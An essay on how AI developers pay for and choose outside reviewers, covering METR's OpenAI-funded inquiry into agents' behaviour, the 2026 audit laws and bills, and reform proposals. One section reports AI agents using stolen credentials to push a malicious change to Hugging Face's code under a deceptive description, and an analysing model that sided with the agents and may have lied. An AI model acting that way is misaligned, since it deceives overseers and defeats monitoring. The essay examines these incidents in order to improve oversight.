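OpenAI had agreed from the start that METR could publish the general scope and terms of the inquiry, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30 of them, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. The report says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. METR published the report on August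 26, at the same time as OpenAI released its own account.

In a footnote, METR acknowledged that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It wrote that this worry affected its judgement while drafting, editing and discussing redactions, although it stands by its substantive claims.

On the forum LessWrong, one critic of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense" because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse access next time. Others replied that OpenAI had twice extended the visit, and that even a limited outside report was much better than OpenAI's account alone. Both sides have a point. The report is good evidence about the seven questions, but it is not a general verdict on OpenAI's safety.

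### What $400,000 of free credits can influence

METR took no payment for the inquiry, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. METR needed the models to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens each, far more than three people could read in six days. Stan (2026) writes in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that OpenAI supplied the credits that paid for the inquiry into its own agents.

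That fairly describes who bore the cost, but the credits differ from a fee because METR could not use them to pay salaries. They were also worth only about 0.6 percent of the $71 million that METR had just raised. METR is very unlikely to have risked its reputation for them, so they are a weak reason to cater to the company under review. The continuing supply of free tokens for METR's other research is a somewhat stronger reason, and future access is a much stronger one than either.

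The credits alone don't create forum shopping. OpenAI had already chosen METR, and there is no sign that it was looking for a more lenient verdict elsewhere. But a developer could give generous credits only to reviewers it liked, leaving stricter ones unable to afford a thorough analysis.

Free credits affect scope and access more directly, because they determine how much evidence a small team can examine. OpenAI started METR at 40 million tokens a minute and later raised the limit to 400 million. It also switched off filters that had been blocking METR's work on hacking material, which METR called crucial. Even if METR had paid full price, it would have needed OpenAI's permission for the higher limit and the filter change. Replacing free credits with a grant would solve the funding problem, but the reviewer still wouldn't control the tools it needs.

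The credits could also have biased the analysis unintentionally, since the researchers may have felt grateful. A more specific problem was that they used an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the transcripts, and about 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on that same model. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

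METR caught that example, but warned that Sol's summaries might have made its overall picture too charitable and that it could not rule out that Sol had lied in some of its analysis. Forum readers asked whether METR could have used another developer's model instead. The report leaves this unclear. A second model would at least have let the team look for disagreements, but it would not have removed the bias if both models tended to excuse other AI agents.

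### Staff who talk to reviewers

Access depends on a company's staff as well as its contracts. METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers during the inquiry, partly to learn how the company had put together the data. A reviewer needs such people to explain what records mean and to mention evidence it would not have known to request.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no further details. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to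 monitoring. The three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety, and feared that its statements about the dismissals would discourage open disagreement. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain exactly what the three had done.

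Outsiders can't tell from the public statements whether OpenAI's dismissals were justified. A developer has good reasons to control sensitive information, METR has strict confidentiality rules of its own, and working with an outside reviewer doesn't entitle an employee to share everything. Justified or not, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious. Staff who don't know what they may share are safest answering only the question asked. The reviewer may then learn less under the same contract, and has no easy way to find out what people chose not to mention.

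### What current assessments leave out

Brundage and colleagues argue that frontier AI receives less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Readers can rarely learn from public information what the precise conditions of a test were, whether its results apply more generally, or whether anyone softened or withheld bad findings.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, based on how much a reviewer can establish without relying on the company's word. Reviewers at the lowest level depend heavily on information from the developer and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. Reviewers at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest level. They consider the second level a realistic goal for the leading developers, but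 think the top two are not yet feasible.

The main gap between the first two levels is that reviewers see too little of the company as a whole. A test of one model may not show whether the developer protects it from theft, how it uses more capable models internally, or who can overrule a safety team. The result can also go out of date within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it. A clean result should therefore not count as approval of the company's safety practices, or even of a later version of the model.

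The paper has about 45 authors, and several work for organisations that could benefit if outside audits became common, including METR, Apollo and the product-testing company UL Solutions. Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which proposes in the paper how audits should work. These authors have an interest in finding current scrutiny inadequate. But they know the private arrangements better than most critics do, and METR's own accounts of its work support the paper's claims about developers' influence.

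The paper appeared in January 2026, before METR's joint assessment and the Hugging Face inquiry. Those two reviews covered internal models and drew on private records, so they went further than a test of a single public model. Developers will sometimes allow this deeper review, but in both cases they could still withhold information from the public.

### Do developer-paid reviewers reach kinder verdicts?

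There appears to be no study comparing the verdicts of developer-paid AI reviewers with those of other reviewers on the same models, so nobody can say whether the paid reviewers are more lenient, or by how much. Counting favourable reports would not help much, because different reviewers test for different dangers.

Evidence from other fields makes some leniency likely when a developer chooses and pays the reviewer. It is a poor guide to how much leniency to expect, because judgements about new kinds of AI risk are much harder to check. Within AI, METR's disclosures show that concern for access has influenced decisions about what to publish, but they don't show that METR changed a main conclusion or that a paid firm would have done worse with the same access.

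AI reviews would be unusually easy to compare if developers allowed it. OpenAI could give exact copies of the same 1,300 or so transcripts to several teams working under different terms, whereas a second team can't retake last month's smoke sample. Comparing METR's drafts with its published report would take less work. METR sent OpenAI six versions between August 1 and 21, the last two after its final visit. Someone with permission to read the August 19 draft could check what changed in the published report after OpenAI commented, much as Griffin and Tang compared S&P's model with the ratings S&P published.

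## What the 2026 laws and bills on AI audits say about choice and payment

METR reviewed AI companies because they agreed to it. On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor. California and New York already had safety and reporting rules for these companies but did not require an audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

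Once the law requires a review, a developer can no longer decline it. The requirement also creates a market for reviews, as the FDA's 1981 rule did for ethics review. The new AI laws and bills differ in how much they leave to that market.

Several of the 2026 laws and bills rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that government licenses or approves to assess AI developers or their systems. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the case for IVOs, which is that legislators understand advanced AI less well than the companies building it, and that fixed rules go out of date. Private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition among them should keep their standards current. The scholar Gillian Hadfield calls such schemes "regulatory markets".

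The argument about expertise is strong, but the one about competition depends on whom the verifiers compete to please. New York's garages competed for car owners' business, and those with more rivals nearby passed more cars. AI Frontiers similarly objects that developers would typically select and pay their own verifiers.

### The main terms compared

The most detailed scheme is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, which a bipartisan group introduced on July 23. By September the bill had only been referred to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in January 2027. It would create an annual compliance audit and a continuing assessment by a licensed IVO.

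The table compares these with the audit in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and with two laws that California's governor signed on September 9: SB 813, which provides for IVOs, and AB 1405, which regulates AI auditors more generally.

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act IVO assessment | California SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
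| Must the developer have one? | Yes, from 2028 | Yes, if the bill passes | Yes, if the bill passes, for the very largest | No |
| Who selects the reviewer? | Developer | Developer | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer |
| Who pays? | Developer, but not by result | Developer, but not by result | Left to regulations, presumably the developer | Developer may pay; an IVO's fee can't depend on the result |
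| Any limit on dismissal or switching? | No | No | No | No |
| Who gets the report first? | Developer | Developer | Developer and Commerce Department together | Developer, under AB 1405 |
| Who checks the reviewer? | No designated body | No designated body | Commerce Department | State agency, or the accountancy board for accountants |
| What can the reviewer lose if it is wrong? | No penalty in the Act | No penalty in the bill | Its licence | Its IVO designation or its place on the register |

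### What the Illinois auditor examines

The Illinois law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. From January 1, 2028, each developer must also hire an auditor every year to check its compliance.

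Before the developer negotiates anything, the law limits the auditor to checking whether the developer has written the required framework and followed it. The auditor does not judge whether the framework is strict enough. Suppose a developer promises to run one test of whether its model helps with biological weapons, runs it, and releases the model if it passes. An auditor could correctly report full compliance even if the test was too weak to detect the danger.

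One advantage of this narrow scope is that a second auditor could repeat the check, as the engineers in Gujarat did with pollution readings, because whether a company ran a promised test is a question of fact. But the Illinois law doesn't require anyone to repeat any of the auditor's work.

To protect the auditor's independence, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make any payment depend on the result. The ban on paying by result removes the main incentive to inflate ratings in Bolton and colleagues' model. But a strict auditor can still lose next year's contract, because the developer can pay it in full this year and then hire somebody else.

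The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with specialists in the safety of these models, but needs no licence. The law gives the auditor access to all the material it reasonably needs. The developer may ban copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. These restrictions are a sensible way to protect secret model weights, but they could make it harder for an auditor to defend a disputed finding later.

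The developer receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, but must normally describe and justify what it removes. The attorney general could sue over a report that did not comply with the law, but there is no simpler way to challenge a redaction, and no rule gives officials the full text.

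A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For any company large enough to fall under the law, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue. An auditor that reports a violation can expose its client to a fine. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor that misses one, so a lenient auditor mainly risks its reputation.

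Levi and colleagues, writing for companies that will have to comply, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before audits become mandatory, so they can find and fix problems. A trial audit could improve safety, but it would also let a developer see how strict an auditor is before hiring it for the official one, much as banks do with shadow ratings. The Illinois law doesn't require developers to disclose trial audits.

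### Two reviews in the federal bill

The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit closely follows the Illinois one, including the ban on tying the auditor's pay to the result. It would apply to developers that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for their frameworks, which would make it harder for a developer to pass an audit by promising very little.

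Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to retain an IVO. Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO would assess whether the developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, as well as whether the company follows its own rules. They are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

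This question matters more, but a generous answer to it is also easier to defend, because two careful reviewers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model's medical benefits justify a small chance of mass deaths. Ethics boards face the same difficulty with drug trials.

The bill bans results-based pay for the compliance audit but not for the IVO assessment. It leaves the rules on paying IVOs to the Commerce Department, which would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and require IVOs to report their sources of funding. The department could ban results-based fees for IVOs, and would have good reason to, but Congress could remove the doubt by repeating the bill's one-sentence ban for the IVO assessment.

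An applicant for an IVO licence must show that it is independent of the AI industry. But an IVO would probably earn much of its income from a few AI companies, so the meaning of "independent" would depend heavily on the department's rules. Under the bill, the department would have 180 days to write those rules, and developers would have a year after the first suitable IVO is licensed to retain one. The developers' deadline would therefore fall about 18 months after enactment at the earliest.

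### Reports the developer can't intercept

An IVO would have to report at least every six months and could choose to report more often. It would send each report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. This is a significant improvement on Illinois, because a developer couldn't withhold an unfavorable report from the government or delay it for a month.

The rule covers submitted reports but not drafts, so an IVO could still show the developer a draft and revise it before submission, as METR did with its Hugging Face report. Developers need some chance to correct factual errors, so a ban on sharing drafts might do more harm than good. Requiring the IVO to keep every draft and a record of the developer's comments would let officials see what changed. The bill requires the report and its supporting materials to be kept for five years, but doesn't mention drafts.

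After receiving a report, the developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about any recommendations. The IVO has seven days to give the developer a signed opinion on whether the planned response is enough, and the developer forwards this opinion to the department. The developer must also publish a redacted version of the report. If officials think it has removed too much, the department can read the full text and decide whether the redactions are justified. The bill requires the IVO to describe any material limits on what it could examine. Readers would at least learn that a developer had withheld something, which should discourage developers from narrowing the review.

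### Repeat assessments and lost licences

The Commerce Department could order a further assessment at any time, including to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. This could work like the back-checks in Gujarat, but the bill lacks two features that made those checks credible: a minimum frequency and a requirement that a different reviewer do the repeat. The department could apparently choose another IVO, but it could also ask the original one to confirm its own work.

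The department would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that misled it, lost its independence or failed to follow its approved methods. It would also have to do so if models the IVO had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO showed that it had identified the problem in a report and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to carry it out.

This is the strongest incentive for honesty in any of the US texts. It can apply without a disaster, since a repeat assessment could show that the safeguards were inadequate. It could also make IVOs overcautious, because an IVO that lists every conceivable weakness has a defence if something goes wrong, and the developer pays for the extra work. Rating agencies may have reacted this way to the Dodd-Frank Act.

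The threat would be weaker if there were few IVOs. A department that had licensed only two might hesitate to close one, because the other might be unable to take on the closed one's clients. The bill would require GAO to report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence, so Congress should at least learn of a shortage.

### Immunity from lawsuits

The FRONTIER Act gives an IVO that held a licence at the time of its assessment immunity from claims for losses caused by catastrophic risks. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the claimant would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed the law and the department's guidance could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

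The exception doesn't cover property. If an IVO knowingly hid a weakness and the model then carried out a cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of business property but injured nobody, the owners could not sue the IVO for their losses. The bill also forbids IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but it sets daily fines only for developers.

The argument for immunity is that without it there might be no IVOs. The bill's threshold for a catastrophe is more than $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured, and a single lawsuit on that scale could bankrupt a small specialist firm. Firms that did enter the market might charge very high fees or approve almost nothing. This is a good reason to limit liability for honest mistakes, but a much weaker reason to protect an IVO that deliberately conceals a danger. AI Frontiers proposes mandatory insurance instead of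 immunity, which would put insurers' own money at risk.

### Dismissing a strict reviewer

The FRONTIER Act, the Illinois law and California's two laws do not restrict a developer's freedom to dismiss its reviewer or choose another next time, and they do not require the developer to explain a change.

Under the federal bill, dismissing the IVO would not suppress a report it had already submitted. Officials would notice a change of IVO, because the developer must name its IVO in a response to each report. But a developer that expected a bad report could dismiss the IVO before the report was finished. The IVO could refer violations to the US attorney general, and would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Neither kind of referral would help much with a serious weakness that broke no rule and posed no immediate danger.

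The small number of very large developers makes the threat of dismissal more serious. If six developers were shared equally among three IVOs and paid similar fees, each IVO would lose half its assessment income when one client left. If a strict report always led to dismissal and a lenient one only put the IVO's licence at risk, leniency would be more profitable unless the chance of revocation was above 50 percent. Even if only one strict report in five led to dismissal, the chance of revocation would have to be above 10 percent for strictness to be more profitable. An IVO with other income or a conscience may behave better than this simple calculation implies, but it would see the risk of losing a client even if the developer never made a threat.

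Regulators could reduce the problem without a new law. The Commerce Department's conflict-of-interest rules could require a developer to report any dismissal of an IVO and to include the IVO's account of it. The agency implementing SB 813 could adopt a similar requirement, since that law lets the agency consider whether an IVO's contracts keep the IVO free from its client's control.

### When a developer releases the weights

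The FRONTIER Act lists the release of model weights as an example of a "substantial modification". A release counts only if it significantly changes how the developer deploys the model and makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The Commerce Department would write more precise criteria.

The developer would have to publish a report before such a release or at the same time, covering its risk assessments, their results and how far it used a third party. It could therefore publish the report and the weights together, and others can copy the weights as soon as they are public. The bill doesn't require an IVO to approve the release first.

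The IVO might still give a warning in time, because it monitors the developer continuously and has a right to information. The department could also order an assessment at any time, but the bill's example is an assessment "after" a substantial modification. That timing is reasonable for a model the developer can withdraw, but too late for one that anyone can download. The IVO must correct a report within seven days of deciding that its conclusion no longer holds.

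In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could order a model suspended, and violators would face fines of up to $10 million a day. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them. It would not obviously bind an unconnected person who had already downloaded the weights, and it couldn't retrieve the copies.

Neither the bill nor the Illinois law makes release depend on outside approval, so a developer has less reason to shop for a favourable verdict than a drug company, which can't start a trial without one. For the same reason, a strict verdict might not stop a dangerous release. The Illinois law requires a similar report when a developer deploys a substantially modified model, but it doesn't name weight release as an example, and the developer's own framework describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

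### California registers auditors that nobody has to hire

California's SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary, although Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, refers to the state's "new audit requirements". A state agency must write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them by January 2028. Each IVO must report annually on its methods and on changes in its funding that bear on its independence.

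A version of SB 813 passed, although AI Frontiers had reported that the bill failed. The law is much weaker than the shield from lawsuits that AI Frontiers described. A court can consider an audit that followed the state's standards, but the audit doesn't decide the case. An earlier draft would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

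Dropping the presumption reduced developers' incentive to shop for a lenient IVO. A certificate that protects a company in court is worth paying for even if nobody trusts it, and the same is true of a credit rating that regulators rely on. But because the scheme is voluntary, the change also gave developers less reason to seek any review.

SB 813 lets an IVO accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The audits in Gujarat showed that the market rate is not always enough to pay for honest work. A cap on fees would prevent disguised bribes, but a minimum fee may also be needed to prevent superficial reviews.

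AB 1405 regulates auditors that check compliance with California law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that they must register from January 2029, may not audit their own work, and may not assign anyone who has worked for the client on the audited matter in the past 12 months. An auditor must also tell the client what it could not examine. Individual auditors can't seek a job with the client while working on the audit. An earlier version would have barred them from accepting one for 12 months afterwards, but lawmakers removed that ban, so they can apply as soon as the audit ends.

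Registration by itself should not give the public much confidence. An applicant supplies its contact details, qualifications, procedures and a description of up to 500 words, but AB 1405 doesn't explicitly require the agency to verify this information before issuing a registration number. GAO's fake ethics board got onto the federal register because officials didn't check such information. California will accept reports of misconduct, and it can remove an auditor after giving the auditor a chance to correct or contest the problem. The state must also publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

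### Connecticut's pilot and the EU code

Connecticut enacted its AI law, Public Act 26-15, on May 27, 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026). The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) analyzes the bill as the Senate had amended it in April. That version would let the state's consumer protection department run a pilot and approve up to five verifiers to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. A policy institute would evaluate the pilot and make recommendations.

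AI Frontiers reports that certification would help a company in court without giving it complete protection. That help gives a company with a weak case more reason to try all five verifiers. The evaluators could learn more if they counted rejected and withdrawn applications as well as certificates issued, and gave all five verifiers the same test cases.

The EU's 2025 general-purpose AI code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter asks signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, but the developer appoints them. A developer may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the added uncertainty when judging the risk. The exception for a failed search is reasonable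 while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it could also help a developer whose terms few evaluators would accept.

### Choosing the most lenient reviewer or state

A developer could choose the most lenient reviewer under any of the US schemes that let it select one. In Illinois it could pick any independent auditor that met the competence standard. Under the FRONTIER Act it would have to use a licensed IVO, and the Commerce Department could license an IVO only after finding its methods adequate. This would keep out the worst reviewers, but each IVO would propose its own tests and measures when applying for a license, so a developer could still choose the IVO whose approved methods were least likely to expose the developer's particular weaknesses.

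Choosing the most lenient state is harder at present. The Illinois audit duty applies to a developer wherever its auditor is based, and a verifier's approval in Connecticut or California does not exempt the developer. Developers may instead comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document, but only if Illinois has designated it and it requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. A developer that chooses this option and breaks the federal rules also breaks Illinois law.

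The risk would grow if states accepted each other's approved verifiers. The state with the easiest standards could then attract verifiers, and developers everywhere could hire them. Europe's system for certifying medical devices, which the undercover reporters tested with their hip implant, already works somewhat like this.

Even within California, some auditors have a different supervisor. Under AB 1405, licensed accountants satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. Those standards may be stricter than AB 1405's own rules, and accountants have long experience of auditing clients who pay them. Still, a developer that hires an accounting firm also chooses who supervises its auditor.

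The FRONTIER Act would largely end any competition between states, because a single federal department would license IVOs and states could no longer impose new substantive obligations on developers in this area. Illinois would probably lose its audit requirement, while California's rules might partly survive because they mainly regulate auditors. Developers could not avoid the department's standard by choosing an easier state, and no state could require them to meet a higher standard, even if the department's was low.

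## Designs that would keep AI release reviewers independent

Most of the 2026 laws and bills let a developer choose its reviewer, but reformers in finance, medicine and AI have proposed at least seven ways to make reviewers less dependent on the parties they review. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each would block the four channels through which payment can lead to leniency.

| Design | Forum shopping | Catering | Narrowed scope or access | Unconscious bias |
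|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment by a third party | Yes, unless clients can add other verdicts | Mostly | Only if the assigner sets the scope | Partly |
| Pooled fees or a levy | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Back-checks | No | Yes, for facts | No | Partly, for facts |
| Register of every review sought | Yes, if someone acts on it | No | Partly | No |
| Limits on dismissal and other paid work | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
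| Mandatory insurance | Partly | For losses the insurer can pay | Partly | Partly |
| Review by a public body | Yes | Mostly | Only with legal power to demand access | Partly |

None of these designs fully removes unconscious bias. Forensic experts leaned towards their side even when researchers had assigned them to it at random, and an AI reviewer may have friends and former colleagues at the company under review.

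### The assignment board that Congress almost created

The most detailed plan for taking the choice of reviewer away from clients came close to becoming US law. In May 2010 Senators Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican, offered it as an amendment to the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act. The Senate passed the amendment 64 to 35, according to the political blog Crooks and Liars.

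The SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011) includes the text of a proposal for assigning credit ratings as an appendix. Under the proposal, a bank with a new collateralized debt obligation or similar product would apply to a Credit Rating Agency Board for the first rating instead of choosing an agency itself. The board would pick a qualified agency. It would have to consider methods such as a lottery or a rotation, and it could not take the bank's preference into account. Representatives of investors would hold a majority of the board's seats.

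The bank would still pay the agency a reasonable fee. An agency could turn down an assignment if it explained why in writing. Each year the board would evaluate every agency, partly by how the securities it had rated performed, and could send more work to the better ones. Agencies would therefore still compete, but for the board's approval instead of the banks'.

The plan had one large gap because a bank could still buy extra ratings from agencies it chose. If the board's agency rated a CDO AA, the bank could seek AAA from another. The bank would have to disclose which rating came from the board's agency, so investors could discount the other one. But a fund whose rules required only one AAA rating might have been willing to accept the bank's chosen rating. The day after the vote, Barr (2010) reported in *No Franken-scare for Moody's* that investors in the agencies doubted the amendment would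 do the companies further financial damage.

House and Senate negotiators then replaced the amendment with section 939F of the final Act, which gave the SEC 24 months to study the idea. After that, the SEC was to set up an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", using the Senate's design unless it found a better one. This wording let the SEC avoid acting by never deciding that a system was necessary, and Congress set no deadline for that decision.

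The SEC's staff published the study in December 2012, about five months late. According to the law firm Orrick, the staff described three options: an assignment system, changes to an existing programme that encouraged unpaid ratings, and other ways of paying agencies. They recommended none of these and suggested a public discussion. The staff had reviewed 32 comment letters, six from rating agencies, according to JD Supra. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* reported that most participants in the securitisation market opposed assignment.

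At the discussion in May 2013, S&P's president, Douglas Peterson, warned that assigning rating agencies could be slow and costly and could create new conflicts. Representative Scott Garrett objected that a government that assigns an agency gives it "a tacit endorsement", which would encourage investors to rely on ratings even more (Carrier Management (2013)). In favor of assignment, Hall (2013), in *Opening Statement of Stephen Hall*, argued on behalf of the advocacy group Better Markets that Dodd-Frank's other reforms would not do enough about conflicts of interest. SEC commissioner Aguilar (2013) was sympathetic, noting in *Addressing Conflicts of Interest in the Credit Ratings Industry* that agencies had later cut over 90 percent of the AAA ratings on subprime mortgage securities from 2006 and 2007 to junk, but he called only for better processes and did not back a particular system.

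The programme for unpaid ratings did not look like a good substitute. It made issuers share their data so that an agency they had not hired could also publish a rating. Franken (2013), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, told the Senate that it had produced one or two ratings by the time of the study. An agency that hopes to win issuers' business has little reason to criticise their products for free.

No such board was created. According to Brookings' *Credit rating agency reform is incomplete*, written six years after the Act, the SEC had taken no further action since 2013. In 2020 an SEC advisory panel reopened the question of how rating agencies should be paid. Commissioner Hester Peirce told a meeting that every payment model "brings with it its own set of conflicts" (Structured Finance Association's *SFA Overview of FIMSAC Credit Ratings Subcommittee Meeting* (2020)). The panel then voted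 16 to 1 to recommend more disclosure (Bloomberg Law's *SEC Advisory Panel Seeks More Credit Rating Agency Disclosures* (2020)).

Joffe (2013), a former Moody's Analytics director who spoke at the 2013 event, offers one explanation for the SEC's inaction in *Mr. Ratings Reformer Goes to Washington*. He wrote that most serious comments came from the agencies and others who liked the existing system. He argued that regulators talk mainly to the firms they regulate and prefer small changes because bold ones carry political risk. He thought 20 well-argued letters from supporters of reform would have changed the outcome. That seems optimistic, since the SEC was allowed to do nothing, which is what the industry wanted.

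Assignment also had a practical problem, because in 2011 three agencies accounted for about 94 percent of outstanding ratings on structured products. A lottery would have sent either most deals to the same three agencies or many deals to firms with little experience. *Nothing Should Be Random About Rating Agency Assignments*, published in HuffPost, called the range of qualifications among approved agencies "frightening to contemplate" under random assignment. Brookings considered such difficulties manageable, and recommended assignment only for structured products, where a few banks provided most of the business and so had the most power over the agencies.

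Nobody tried the assignment system the amendment proposed, so the amendment's failure is little evidence about whether assignment works. In Gujarat, a package of changes to pollution audits that included assignment made the reports much more honest.

### Who would assign the reviewers?

In medicine, the legal scholar Trudo Lemmens has proposed that regulators decide which ethics board reviews each study. This would be easier now than in the 1990s because one board often covers every site in a trial, so the regulator would make one assignment instead of dozens. The best argument against it is that a board that gets its work from a regulator could let files pile up. The regulator could assign studies only to boards that meet a time limit, but it would then have to make sure that they weren't skimming to meet it.

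Deciding who should sit on the assigning body is harder for AI. Franken and Wicker gave investors the majority because investors lose money when a rating is wrong. An AI-assisted epidemic or cyberattack would harm the general public, who have no trade association. Hospitals, banks and power companies might supply some members, since they would be likely targets or would have to deal with the damage.

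Rewarding good reviewers with more work would also be harder for AI than for bonds. A board can check bond ratings against later defaults, but it can't wait for AI catastrophes to learn which reviewers are good. It could instead give reviewers test models with planted flaws and send more work to those who find them, though reviewers may then prepare for the kinds of flaw that testers tend to plant.

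The body that assigns reviewers would also need to set the questions they answer and the minimum access they get. Otherwise, a developer that could no longer pick a lenient reviewer could limit a strict one to a narrow contract, a few transcripts and two days on site.

### Pooling the money

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that AI companies pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would choose and pay the reviewers. Each company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million each.

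Pooling fees weakens the link between a reviewer's verdict and its income. If three reviewers each have two clients that pay equal fees, a reviewer that loses one client loses half its assessment income. If all six clients instead pay into a pool that supports the reviewers equally, one client's departure reduces each reviewer's assessment income by only a sixth, and clients can't leave the pool if the law requires them to pay.

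Koivula and Tlaie suggest starting with voluntary contributions, with the first tranche coming from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. That would be quick, but companies that dislike the fund's findings could contribute less the following year, and the fund's managers would know this. A levy would avoid this problem but would require a law. It may also be unfair to a company that builds one cautious model and pays as much as a reckless rival.

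The Gujarat experiment tested pooled funding only in combination with other changes, so nobody has measured what pooling achieves alone. It probably achieves little if developers still choose their reviewers, because reviewers would still have to please developers to get money from the pool. Pooling also doesn't give reviewers access, which METR needed from OpenAI more than it needed free computing.

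### Back-checks on AI tests

Back-checks suit AI well in one respect, because a second team can test an exact copy of the model. Results still vary with chance and with how skilfully each team prompts the model, so a modest difference between the teams' results shouldn't count as misconduct.

Because AI reviews are few, it would be better to check some tests within every review than to check whole reviews at random. If an inspector checks one review in five at random, a reviewer who does three a year has a 51 percent chance of getting through the year unchecked. Suppose instead that a second team reruns some of the tests in each review. If a review contains 50 tests and the reviewer has misreported five, a team that reruns ten at random has about a 69 percent chance of picking at least one of the five.

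Somebody has to run these checks and punish bad reviewers. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the nonprofit that inspects the auditors of US listed companies. This body could take away a reviewer's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. They also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for studies of audit quality, and the results to be made public.

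Each extra team that sees a secret model adds some risk of a leak, and the computing can be expensive. The more serious objection, as with ethics review, is that reruns can expose invented results but not overly generous judgements of real ones.

### Recording every attempt

A register would list each reviewer that a developer approached about a model, what the developer asked it to examine, and how the engagement ended. It would have to include trial audits and informal opinions, because a developer could otherwise use them to learn the likely verdict privately and avoid commissioning a formal review that it expected to fail.

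When the FDA considered a disclosure rule for ethics reviews, it asked how it would catch anyone who failed to disclose. It would help to require both the developer and the reviewer to file a short notice within days of their first confidential discussion. The developer could then hide a failed attempt only if the reviewer also broke the law, and a reviewer who has just lost the contract has no reason to do that for the developer. Early filing also means that both sides report before they know the verdict.

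This is probably the cheapest design. Its main drawback is that developers may stop asking for early advice if every conversation goes on their record. Exempting advice would solve that, but developers could then relabel trial audits as advice. It may be better to record both and at first show the entries only to regulators and later reviewers.

No experiment has tested such a register. The case for it rests on the models of reviewer shopping, in which disclosure helps only if someone acts on it. For AI, the simplest rule would require a later reviewer to answer an earlier reviewer's written objections before approving a release.

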